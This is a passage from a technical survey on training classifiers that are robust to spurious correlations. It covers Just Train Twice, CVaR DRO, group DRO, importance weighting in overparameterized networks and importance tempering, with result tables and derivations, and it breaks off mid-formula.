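The paper also gives each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data: 15.92 for waterbirds on land, 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land. Multiplying these by the groups' training shares, from the counts in *ExMap*, gives the contents of the error set. The share of group $g$ after upweighting is then

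$$\frac{n_g + (\lambda_{\text{up}} - 1)\,e_g}{n + (\lambda_{\text{up}} - 1)\,|E|},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group, $e_g$ is the number of these in the error set, and $n$ is the size of the training set. For waterbirds on land and $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 100$, this is $(56 + 99 \times 49)/(4{,}795 + 99 \times 257) = 4{,}907/30{,}238$, or 16.2%.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of error set | Share of training data | Share after upweighting |
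|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 19.1% | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 26.5% | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 52.9% | 22.0% | 48.0% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1.6% | 73.0% | 12.9% |

A larger $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ would not raise the worst group's share much further. As the factor grows, the share approaches the group's precision, 19.1%, because the error set eventually makes up nearly all of the data. The 4,900 copies also come from only 49 photographs, so the second model needs strong regularisation to avoid memorising them.

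About half of the error set is waterbirds on water, a group in which the spurious correlation holds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a briefly trained model tends to predict "landbird". In their conference slides, they also suggest that the water is hard to see in some of these pictures.

These images are useful. In the original training data, 85% of images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background. After upweighting, the figures are 68% and 56%, so the background is a weak predictor of the bird type. If JTT left waterbirds on water out of the error set, the figures would be 13% and 56%. The correlation would then reverse, and a model could use water as a sign of a landbird.

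Consistent with this arithmetic, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed all waterbirds on water from the error set. They also used the true group labels to upweight only the examples that contradict the correlation, which gave 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, better than ERM but well below JTT. The balance between the groups therefore matters as well as finding the exceptions.

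### The other three error sets

On CelebA, the error set contains 94.7% of the blond men, but they make up only 9.4% of it. Based on the enrichment figures, about three-quarters of the set is blond women, who again follow the correlation. Setting $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 50$ raises the share of blond men in the training data from 0.9% to about 8%, and that of blond people of either gender from 15% to about 72%.

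In CivilComments, the makeup of the error set depends more on class than on identity. For every identity, toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training set, and non-toxic ones are at most 0.09 times as common. The first model must therefore have labelled almost every comment that mentions one of these identities as non-toxic. JTT thus has much the same effect as upweighting the toxic class, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simple class balancing matches group DRO on this dataset.

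The first model's errors are least informative on MultiNLI. Neutral pairs with a negation word, the worst group, are only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data. The error set includes 67.1% of these pairs, which implies that the first model misclassified about 30% of all training examples. Upweighting the errors by a factor of 6 raises the group's share of the training data only from 1.0% to about 1.7%.

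### Accuracy on the four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM, LfF, group DRO and CVaR DRO, which repeatedly shifts weight to the examples with the highest current losses. They tuned their own runs of all these methods for worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments-WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
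| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Share of the gap between ERM and group DRO that JTT closes | 75% | 81% | 48% | 95% |

JTT has the highest worst-group accuracy on every dataset among the methods that don't use group labels for the training data. On average, it gains 16.2 points over ERM and closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. The share it closes is smallest on MultiNLI, where the error set was least informative. The average share is given as 85% in an earlier abstract of the paper and 73% in the slides, which report slightly different accuracies.

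The 95% on CivilComments is partly due to a weaker group DRO baseline. Group DRO cannot handle the 16 overlapping groups directly, so Liu and colleagues ran it on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of the identities. It therefore did not minimise the loss on the groups they evaluated it on. They also left out the adjustment for small groups, which the group DRO results on the other three datasets include.

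Differences of a few points between methods also depend on tuning. LfF's result on CelebA is 70.6% in the slides and 77.2% in the paper. This 6.6-point gap is larger than JTT's 3.9-point lead over LfF on that dataset in the paper.

These gains lower average accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments-WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 95.6% | 82.4% | 92.6% |
| JTT | 93.3% | 88.0% | 78.6% | 91.1% |
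| Group DRO | 93.5% | 92.9% | 81.4% | 88.9% |

JTT loses 4.2 points on average compared with ERM. The largest loss is 7.6 points on CelebA, where JTT is also 4.9 points below group DRO. A likely reason is the composition of the error set. A model that sees blond people in 72% of its training examples will tend to predict "blond" too often on data where they make up about 15%. In *Change is Hard*, a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found more generally that higher worst-group accuracy can come with lower worst-case precision, meaning that more of the model's predictions of some class are wrong.

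JTT also takes more computing time than two ordinary training runs. An epoch on the enlarged Waterbirds set takes about six times as long because it has 30,238 images instead of 4,795. Each candidate pair of $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ requires training a separate final model.

### Which examples matter, and when

If JTT works by changing the proportions of the groups, the particular images in the error set should matter little. Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by replacing each image in the error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.0%. The test set has 642 images of waterbirds on land, which makes the sampling error more than one point, so this difference is negligible.

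Another experiment seems to contradict this result but agrees with it, because it changed the proportions of the groups. Replacing only the error-set images that follow the correlation with random images that also follow it lowered worst-group accuracy considerably. In the error set, 136 of the 140 images that follow the correlation are waterbirds on water. A random draw of 140 would contain only about 32 waterbirds on water, and the rest would be landbirds on land.

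The first model therefore serves mainly as a rough detector of groups. The photographs it misclassifies need to come from the right groups in suitable proportions, but they don't have to be especially instructive. A mislabelled training image can also enter the error set, and JTT then repeats the wrong label 100 times.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the error set has to stay fixed. On Waterbirds, they started with the errors of a first model trained for 50 epochs, then replaced the error set every $K$ epochs with the final model's current errors. They retuned the other settings for each $K$.

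| | $K = 10$ | $K = 20$ | $K = 30$ | $K = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| Average accuracy | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |

Updating the error set every 10 or 20 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy, but updating it every 30 or 50 epochs did no harm. The result for 50 epochs is slightly above the 86.7% of standard JTT. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the error set fixed appears to be critical. One plausible explanation is that frequent updates remove an image's extra weight as soon as the model has fitted it, and the model then drifts back to relying on the background. Liu and colleagues leave the cause open.

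### CVaR DRO: a bound without group labels

CVaR DRO takes frequent updating to its limit, by choosing new examples at every step. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. Writing $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$, the objective is

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \ell_i \quad \text{with} \quad q_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i q_i = 1,\; q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

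The cap on $q_i$ keeps all the weight from going to one example. If $\alpha n$ is a whole number, spreading the weight evenly over the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses gives the maximum.

This objective bounds the training loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, even if nobody has defined the group. Take a group with $n_g \ge \alpha n$ examples, and set $q_i = 1/n_g$ for its members and 0 for everyone else. These weights add up to 1 and respect the cap, because $1/n_g \le 1/(\alpha n)$. They are therefore among the choices that the maximum covers, and the weighted sum is the group's average loss. It follows that

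$$\hat{L}_g(\theta) \le J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \frac{n_g}{n} \ge \alpha.$$

JTT has no comparable bound, and yet CVaR DRO did worse on all four datasets. One reason is that the bound was too weak to help at the values of $\alpha$ that worked best in practice. On Waterbirds, the search over 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 chose $\alpha = 0.2$, although the worst group makes up 1.2% of the data. For a group smaller than $\alpha$, the same argument gives only

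$$\hat{L}_g(\theta) \le \frac{\alpha n}{n_g} J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha),$$

so the loss of the waterbirds on land could be 17 times the CVaR loss.

A smaller $\alpha$ restores the bound, but the objective can then miss most of a minority group. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues also tried $\alpha = 0.00852$, exactly the share of blond men, and this value did best. The objective then puts its weight on only 1,387 images at a time. Blond men made up a slightly larger share of these images than of JTT's error set, but the images included only 13% of all blond men, while JTT's error set included nearly 95%. Most of the images with high losses came from other groups.

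CVaR DRO's selection also changed during training. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the highest-loss fifth of the images fluctuated between 1% and 10%, and at some points that fifth included as few as 20% of all waterbirds on land. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share fell steadily. The experiment with JTT's update interval suggests that this instability does harm, although CVaR DRO also differs from JTT in giving the remaining examples no weight.

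Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, identified a more basic limitation. They consider the CVaR of the error rate, where each example has a loss of 1 if the model misclassifies it and 0 otherwise. If the model's average error rate is $r$, the highest-loss fraction $\alpha$ contains as many of the errors as will fit, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{r}{\alpha}\right).$$

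This CVaR depends only on the number of errors, not on which examples they are. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a Waterbirds model that misclassifies 48 training images has a CVaR of 5%. The 48 could be nearly all of the waterbirds on land or just over 1% of the landbirds on land. A model that minimises average error therefore also minimises this CVaR, so no deterministic classifier can improve on ERM by this measure.

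In practice, training minimises cross-entropy, for which the result does not hold, so CVaR DRO and ERM can still produce different models. But the theorem shows that optimising for the worst-off examples is different from optimising for a particular group. Zhai and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing at random among several models for each prediction. If five models are each 90% accurate and no two are wrong on the same example, the CVaR error at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.2, compared with 1 for a single model of the same accuracy. This spreads the errors over more examples but does not identify the groups.

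### Dependence on group labels for validation

JTT trains without group labels, but its results depend on having them for validation. Liu and colleagues tuned it again using average instead of worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under both criteria.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
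|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned without group labels, JTT drops below the ERM models that Liu and colleagues tuned for worst-group accuracy, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. Upweighting rare groups usually lowers average accuracy, so tuning for average accuracy favours settings that undo the upweighting. Liu and colleagues found that such tuning typically selects weaker regularisation and longer training. The error set is useful for choosing which examples to upweight, but the validation group labels determine how much to upweight them.

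Later comparisons still tune JTT this way. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) extended JTT to two more image datasets, ISIC and UMNIST, and chose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the final model by worst-group validation accuracy. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* did the same for CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, where JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.4% ± 4.8 points and an average accuracy of 75.2%.

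In JTT's defence, a small labelled set may be enough. Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with only part of each validation set:

| Share of the validation set used | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | CelebA, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One-fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One-tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One-twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

According to the paper's caption, accuracy drops on CelebA with one-twentieth of the validation set, but the figures show the drop on Waterbirds. One-tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, and one-twentieth of the CelebA set is 993. Labelling these takes far less work than labelling all 4,795 training images in Waterbirds or 162,770 in CelebA. The search on CelebA also compared few options, with two values of $T$ and three pairs of learning rate and penalty, besides the upweight factor.

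The Waterbirds figure understates how much labelling an ordinary application would need. The validation set has balanced backgrounds, so 11% of its images are waterbirds on land, compared with 1.2% of the training images. A sample of 119 validation images contains about 13 of them. Annotators would have to label about 1,100 images to find 13 in data with the training proportions.

The same balance matters when a method appears to need no group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) presents POTER, a newer reweighting method that reached 89.3% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds when its settings were chosen by mean validation accuracy, and 90.9% with group labels. The paper attributes this small difference to a validation set that represents the test distribution. An average over the balanced Waterbirds validation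 set already gives the rare groups much more influence than they would have in a random sample of the training data.

Yang and colleagues offer an alternative that needs only class labels. They trained more than 10,000 models, including JTT models, and found that choosing settings by worst-class accuracy worked surprisingly well. CelebA illustrates why it can. Liu and colleagues' ERM model correctly classifies 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men. Weighted by each group's share of the training data, its accuracy is about 87% on the blond class, compared with 97% on the non-blond class. The low accuracy on blond men lowers the blond class's accuracy, but only slightly, because they make up 6% of that class. This criterion could miss the worst group if it were a small part of a class that the model otherwise handles well.

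JTT greatly reduces the number of examples that need group labels, but someone still has to identify the at-risk groups to label the validation set. Liu and colleagues point out that defining these groups requires knowing about the spurious correlation behind them, which may be difficult in real applications.

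## Why example weights can lose their effect in large models

Group DRO and JTT both change how much each training example counts. But under standard training, group DRO performed almost no better than ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI. If a network can fit every training example, the weights can affect the course of training without changing the final solution.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, and multiplied the loss on one class by a constant. They tested 17 ratios between the two class weights, from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of test images that the network labelled "dog" followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relation to the weights.

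The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks with equal weights but different random starting points. Each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some randomness and raises the first figure. Even so, the weights caused roughly as much disagreement as a new random start.

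Whether example weights have much effect depends on whether the network can fit the examples it trains on. Shimodaira's theorem suggests a different explanation, that a model does not need weights if it can represent the true relation between input and label. Byrd and Lipton tested this by flipping 5% of the training labels in each class. The classes then overlapped, so no classifier could be right about every image, but the network could still fit the training set. The weights again had little effect.

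The effect of the weights fades slowly. BERT usually needs three or four epochs of fine-tuning, but with extreme weights, its predictions on a dataset of paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. A developer who stops at the usual time would still see an effect.

An $L_2$ penalty preserved some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton point out that this makes the weights hard to use in a principled way, because their influence depends on a penalty that developers normally choose for other reasons. In a residual network, the weights still mattered after 1,000 epochs, but only with batch normalisation, and Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats the cat and dog experiment and again finds that the effect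 disappears, this time after 500 epochs.

### Larger models and the worst group

Byrd and Lipton measured the share of images assigned to each class, not worst-group error. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured worst-group error in models of increasing size, trained with all groups weighted equally. On CelebA they widened a small residual network. On Waterbirds they trained a logistic regression on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. They also built a synthetic dataset of 3,000 points in which a spurious attribute agreed with the label 90% of the time.

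| Dataset | Lowest worst-group test error, model too small to fit all the data | Worst-group test error, models that fit all the data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% at the largest sizes |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% at the largest sizes |

Average test error fell as model size increased on all three datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose the larger model. The small models made more mistakes in training. The best small model on CelebA misclassified 12.4% of the training group it did worst on, but it had learned patterns that also worked on new members of that group.

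Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by the number of examples a model has to memorise. A large model can memorise a difficult example by using incidental noise in its features, which doesn't help it classify other examples. If the model relies on the spurious attribute, it has to memorise the minority examples, for which the attribute is misleading. If it relies on the core feature, which determines the label, it has to memorise every example for which that feature is too noisy. Memorising an example makes the parameters larger, and training tends towards the solution with the smallest parameters.

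Suppose there are 200,000 majority examples and 100 minority examples, and the core feature points to the wrong label 16% of the time. A model that uses an almost noiseless spurious feature has to memorise about 100 examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise about 32,000. Sagawa and colleagues prove that in a linear model of this kind, with enough noise features, worst-group error is at least 2/3 with or without group weights in training. Without the noise features, the weighted model's worst-group error can be below 1/4.

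The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example. Waterbirds has about 19, so the theorem shows how large models can fail but doesn't prove that they fail this way on Waterbirds. The synthetic experiments support the explanation more directly. In them, larger models had lower worst-group error when the majority and minority were the same size, or when the spurious feature carried no information.

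The same reasoning explains why deleting majority examples can work where weighting fails. Deletion reduces the number of examples that a model using the core feature has to memorise, which weighting does not do. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, ten percentage points lower than that of the best weighted network, and almost the same average error.

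### Squared loss: one destination for all weights

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some models the example weights cannot change the end point of training. The result covers any method that minimises a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change at every step. This includes ERM, fixed group weights, group DRO and the second model in JTT.

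The simplest case is a linear model $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$ with squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$. With step size $\eta$ and weights $q_i^{(t)}$, one step of gradient descent is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \left(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\right) x_i.$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so each step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The example weights change only these multiples, so however long training lasts, the total change in $\theta$ lies in the span of the inputs, the set of all their weighted sums.

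If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, exactly one point reachable in this way fits all the labels, so training that brings the loss to zero must end there. Zhai and colleagues prove that the loss goes to zero if the step size is small enough and each example's weight settles at some positive value.

Two examples with three parameters are enough to see this. Let $x_1 = (1,1,0)$ with $y_1 = 1$, and $x_2 = (1,0,1)$ with $y_2 = -1$. Infinitely many models fit both, namely every $\theta = (s,\, 1-s,\, -1-s)$. But training from zero can only reach points of the form

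$$a\,x_1 + b\,x_2 = (a+b,\; a,\; b).$$

Fitting the first label requires $2a + b = 1$ and fitting the second requires $a + 2b = -1$. The only solution is $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, which gives $\theta = (0, 1, -1)$ for any positive example weights.

The weights do change the route. The table shows the model's predictions for the two examples with a step size of 0.5.

| Steps | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
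|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 and −0.25 | −0.35 and −0.85 |
| 10 | 0.94 and −0.94 | 0.30 and −0.96 |
| 100 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 1.00 and −1.00 |

After one step, the model with unequal weights misclassifies the first example. After ten steps it classifies the example correctly, but its output is still far from the target of 1. After 100 steps the two models are the same to two decimal places. Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern in their networks.

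### Logistic loss and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually train with logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy. For two classes labelled 1 and −1, the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m = y f(x)$ is the example's margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. This loss never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters reduces the loss further, so they grow without limit during training. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of the parameter vector.

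Earlier work on unweighted training showed that this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier,

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{MM}} = \underset{\lVert\theta\rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\; \min_i\; y_i\,(\theta \cdot x_i),$$

the one that keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. When the margins are large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so the examples with the smallest margins account for nearly all of it.

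The exponential also explains why weights stop mattering. A weight $w$ on such an example gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)},$$

which is the loss of an unweighted example whose margin is smaller by $\ln w$. For $w = 100$ the shift is 4.6. That is a large handicap when a typical margin is 5, but less than 1% of a margin of 500. As the parameters grow, the shift becomes negligible.

Repeating an example doesn't move the maximum-margin classifier either, because the copies all lie at the same distance from the boundary. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) note in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that a weight of 100 is equivalent to including an example 100 times, and JTT upweights its error set by repeating examples in this way. In the two-example case above, the classifier still points in the direction of $(0,1,-1)$.

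Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how quickly a weighted linear model approaches this limit. After $t$ steps, their bound on the distance from the maximum-margin direction is proportional to

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\Vert\, w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}.$$

Here $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin, and $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be. The term $D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \Vert w)$ measures how far the weights are from $p^*$, which gives each example's contribution to the maximum-margin solution. The weights therefore affect the speed of convergence, and emphasising examples near the boundary can increase it.

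The factor $\log t$ makes convergence extremely slow. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million, so the limit may be a poor guide to how a model behaves after an ordinary training run. Xu and colleagues also show that the example weights have a lasting effect if a linear model cannot separate the training data, because the model must misclassify some examples and the weights influence which ones.

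Zhai and colleagues extend the result from fixed to changing weights. As long as every weight converges to a positive value, the direction of the linear model still converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, so updating the weights during training, as group DRO does, does not by itself keep the weights from losing their effect.

### Wide networks and regularisation

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but a sufficiently wide one behaves almost as if it were. Its parameters move so little during training that a linear approximation around the starting point describes it well:

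$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The argument about spans applies again, with the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ in place of the input $x$. For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that, after enough training, the outputs of the weighted network and the ERM network differ by at most order $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the width of the layers. Making the network 16 times as wide halves this bound.

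An $L_2$ penalty changes the end point because the model no longer fits the labels exactly. In the two-example case, adding $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the weighted loss gives these final predictions:

| Penalty $\mu$ | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 1.00 and −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 and −0.98 | 0.91 and −0.99 |
| 1 | 0.33 and −0.33 | −0.13 and −0.60 |

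The weights determine whether the model classifies the first example correctly when the penalty is 1, but they hardly matter when it is 0.01. Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of this for wide networks with squared loss. If the regularised network's average training loss falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Regularisation can therefore preserve the effect of the weights only if it keeps the training loss from becoming small.

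The condition is about the loss, which can stay high even when the model classifies every example correctly. With equal weights and a penalty of 1, the model above gets both examples right, but its predictions of 0.33 and −0.33 are far from their targets.

For logistic loss, the conclusion is weaker. The linear approximation becomes inaccurate as the parameters grow, so Zhai and colleagues' result for wide networks requires regularisation. If the training loss is below $\varepsilon$, the weighted network must agree with an unweighted maximum-margin classifier on inputs where the latter has a margin of at least $C/\sqrt{-\log 2\varepsilon}$, for some constant $C$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers this threshold by only about a third, so the two classifiers can still disagree near the decision boundary.

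### Why JTT can still work

The theorems apply to linear models and very wide, fully connected networks that train until the loss is nearly zero. JTT's experiments meet neither condition. On Waterbirds, its very strong $L_2$ penalty keeps the loss from approaching zero. Under both the theorem for squared loss and the two-example calculation, weights can affect the trained model when the loss stays away from zero.

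JTT's weaker results also fit this explanation. JTT lost its advantage over ERM when it was tuned for average accuracy. This tuning typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, which are closer to the conditions of the theorems. However, the search could also change the upweight factor, which may have contributed to the loss.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help on some easy tasks, but argue that it is not a general solution, since benchmarks including WILDS showed little improvement over ERM in real applications. JTT's gain on CivilComments-WILDS is an exception.

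Group DRO's 17-point lead over ERM on Waterbirds under standard training is harder to reconcile with the theory, because both networks fitted every training image. The proofs do not cover the ResNet-50 in that experiment, which has finite width, batch normalisation and an activation function with a kink at zero, while the wide-network theorems require a smooth one. Byrd and Lipton found that batch normalisation preserves some of the weights' effect, which may partly explain Group DRO's lead.

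A deeper limitation of the wide-network theorems is that in a very wide network of this kind, the features barely change during training. Ordinary networks learn new features, and example weights might influence which ones they learn. The theorems cannot rule this out because their approximation excludes feature learning.

The theorems also do not imply that the common end point is bad for every group. That end point depends on the training examples and the starting parameters, so Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model.

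### Losses that preserve the effect of weights

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the exponential tail of the loss and propose one that decreases more slowly:

$$\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(m) = \begin{cases} \ell_{\text{left}}(m) & \text{if } m < \beta, \\ \dfrac{1}{[m - (\beta - 1)]^{\alpha}} & \text{if } m \ge \beta. \end{cases}$$

The function $\ell_{\text{left}}$ can be a rescaled logistic loss. For large margins, the weighted loss is about $w/m^\alpha$, or $1/(m\,w^{-1/\alpha})^\alpha$. A weight of 100 with $\alpha = 1$ therefore acts like dividing the margin by 100. Unlike subtracting 4.6, this removes the same fraction of the margin as the parameters grow. Wang and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained with this loss converges to a direction that depends on the weights.

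If one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other, the usual importance weight for the rare class is $\tau$, but the best weight is about $\tau^3$ by their theorem for $\alpha = 1$. The reasoning is simpler if the inputs are almost perpendicular to one another and equally long, because each example's margin then depends mainly on its own coefficient $c_i$ in the classifier. Minimising $\sum_i w_i/c_i$ for a fixed $\sum_i c_i^2$ makes $c_i$ proportional to $w_i^{1/3}$. For the rare class to contribute as much as the common one, $w^{1/3}$ must equal $\tau$, which gives a weight of 1,000 when the imbalance is 10 to 1.

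With these weights, the test error on balanced classes approaches zero as the problem grows in a suitable way, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe. The proof assumes two well-behaved clusters of inputs and far more dimensions than examples.

Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks past the point of fitting all the data. They used a cat and dog dataset with a 10 to 1 imbalance, and a 2% sample of CelebA with only 33 images in its smallest group. Weighting improved the results with the new loss but had little effect with cross-entropy. Test accuracy differed by at most 9% between the weighted losses. They raised the usual weights to the power of 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA, the highest exponents that kept training stable, so these experiments do not test the cubic rule itself.

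Early stopping improved the results with both losses. With early stopping, the new loss had a statistically significant advantage only on the cat and dog images, which suggests that it mainly helps developers who want to train until the network fits all the training data.

#### Importance tempering and logit adjustment

Another way to preserve the effect is to keep the exponential loss but move the group's factor inside it. Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, minimise

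$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-y_i\, f(x_i;\theta)\, s_{g_i}\right),$$

where $s_g$ is smaller for groups that need more attention. In the limit, training looks for small parameters that give each example in group $g$ a margin of at least $1/s_g$. Halving $s_g$ doubles the margin that the group requires.

In the two-example case, suppose the second example requires a margin of 2 instead of 1. The smallest parameters that meet both requirements are $(-\frac{1}{3}, \frac{4}{3}, -\frac{5}{3})$. For a new input $(1,0,0)$, this model predicts $-\frac{1}{3}$, which puts the input in the second class. The original end point, $(0,1,-1)$, predicts 0 for this input regardless of the example weights.

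Logit adjustment uses a similar idea, changing the scores (logits) that a network gives to classes before it converts them to probabilities. During training, some methods add a constant to each class's logit, and others multiply the logits by a constant. Adding a constant shifts the margin, as an ordinary weight does, so the effect fades, whereas multiplying changes the required margins and has a lasting effect. Zhai and colleagues note that this distinction, established in earlier work, also follows from their theorem.

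Lu and colleagues compared tempering with other methods. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy in per cent. For CIFAR-10, the groups are the classes, five of which had 100 times as many training examples as the other five.

| Dataset | ERM | Weighted loss | Group DRO | Importance tempering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100:1 imbalance | 21.5 | 33.2 | – | 57.2 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 82.1 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
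| CelebA, strong penalty | 47.8 | 83.8 | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | – | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 89.5 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 75.9 |

In the rows without a strong penalty, the comparison with ERM is misleading for the last three datasets, because the ERM scores match those of the fully trained networks in the original group DRO experiments, while the group DRO scores match those of the early-stopped networks. Tempering beats group DRO by about a point on CelebA, which is less than the sampling error on that dataset's worst group. It falls short of group DRO's best result on Waterbirds and its result on MultiNLI.

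The large gain on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to groups that cut across classes, because it comes from scaling the parameters that compute each class's score. When Lu and colleagues scaled each example's features instead, worst-class accuracy was only 25.9%. They note that only this second method can be used when groups and classes differ, as in Waterbirds.

Lu and colleagues also claim to refute the hypothesis that overparameterisation makes networks rely on spurious features. On CelebA, the highest worst-group accuracy was 85.0% with ordinary weights, at a width of 20, and 86.7% with tempering, at a width of 100. These are averages of two runs. Lu and colleagues stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had trained their networks until they fitted the data. The result suggests that larger networks can be useful with tempering,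 but it does not test the hypothesis on networks trained to fit the data, which is the case it was about.

Tempering still requires group labels and a choice of $s_g$. For imbalanced classes, a generalisation bound suggests setting $s_g$ proportional to the square root of the number of examples in each class, which matched experiments on two image datasets. For spurious correlations, the best value also depends on how informative the core feature is and how easy it is to learn, so Lu and colleagues recommend tuning $s_g$.

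### The trade-off between groups

Giving a minority group larger margins reduces performance on the majority. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) calculate this tradeoff for a linear model on data with one core and one spurious feature direction. Their "importance weights" change the targets instead of the loss weights. The model has to predict $\pm 1/\Delta_g$ for group $g$, so a smaller $\Delta_g$ gives that group a larger margin, as tempering does.

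Suppose the core and spurious features are equally strong, with a total strength of $R$, and the data have $d$ dimensions. The error on group $g$ is then approximately

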